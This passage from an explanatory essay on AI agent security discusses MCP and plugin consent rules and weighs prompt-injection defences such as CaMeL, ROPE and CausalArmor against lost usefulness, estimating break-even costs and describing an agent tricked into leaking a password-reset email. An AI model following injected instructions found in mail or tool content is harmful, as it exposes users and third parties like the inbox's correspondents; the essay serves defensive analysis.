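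MCP leaves most of this work to the companies that use it. TechInformed's *NSA warns enterprises over security gaps in AI agent protocol* reports that the MCP specification states that the protocol can give programs access to data and let them run code. The specification sets out principles for user consent, privacy and tool safety, but says the protocol can't enforce them. A platform can therefore exchange MCP messages correctly and still fail to ask the user before taking a dangerous action.

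OpenAI's original plugin rules, from 2023, allowed a plugin to communicate only through its own web domain and gave it user identifiers that lasted no longer than a day, which made long-term tracking harder. OpenAI could enforce these restrictions automatically because they were technical, but its current rule against misleading tool descriptions needs a reviewer to recognise the deception.

Anthropic leaves some decisions to users and developers, such as whether to trust a skill that fetches outside pages and which programs MCP's software kit may start. A company that installs plugins on either platform therefore has to set its own limits.

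### How much risk is convenience worth?

Strict defences make agents less useful. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* describes ways to constrain agents that "explicitly prevent them from solving arbitrary tasks". Users may reasonably object, because they often want an agent to avoid having to plan every step themselves.

*CausalArmor* (2026) argues that a practical defence must above all preserve speed and usefulness on harmless tasks, because most real use is harmless. Its defence cleans up text only when untrusted content seems to drive the agent's decision. In the paper's tests, this stopped nearly all attacks and added little delay.

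The results from *AutoDojo* allow a rough estimate of the trade-off. Suppose one task in 1,000 contains an attack. Over 1,000 tasks with GPT-4o-mini, CaMeL would prevent about 0.5 successful attacks on average, but the agent would complete about 404 fewer tasks. CaMeL would be worth using only if a successful attack did at least as much harm as about 770 failed tasks. For ROPE, which blocks fewer harmless tasks, the figure is about 150.

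With Claude Haiku 4.5, which already resists most attacks, the figure for CaMeL rises to about 23,000. That estimate is very uncertain because so few attacks succeeded. The calculation assumes that attacks stay as rare as they are now, but criminals may attack more often if agents become more common and less protected.

If a task fails, the user may lose only a few minutes searching for the flight themselves, but if an attacker steals a password-reset email, the user could lose their bank account. The case for convenience is therefore strong for an agent that can only search for public information, where an attacker can do little harm, and much weaker for one that can read mail and make payments. Ana is also at risk, because the inbox contains her messages too, and she had no say in which plugins could read them.
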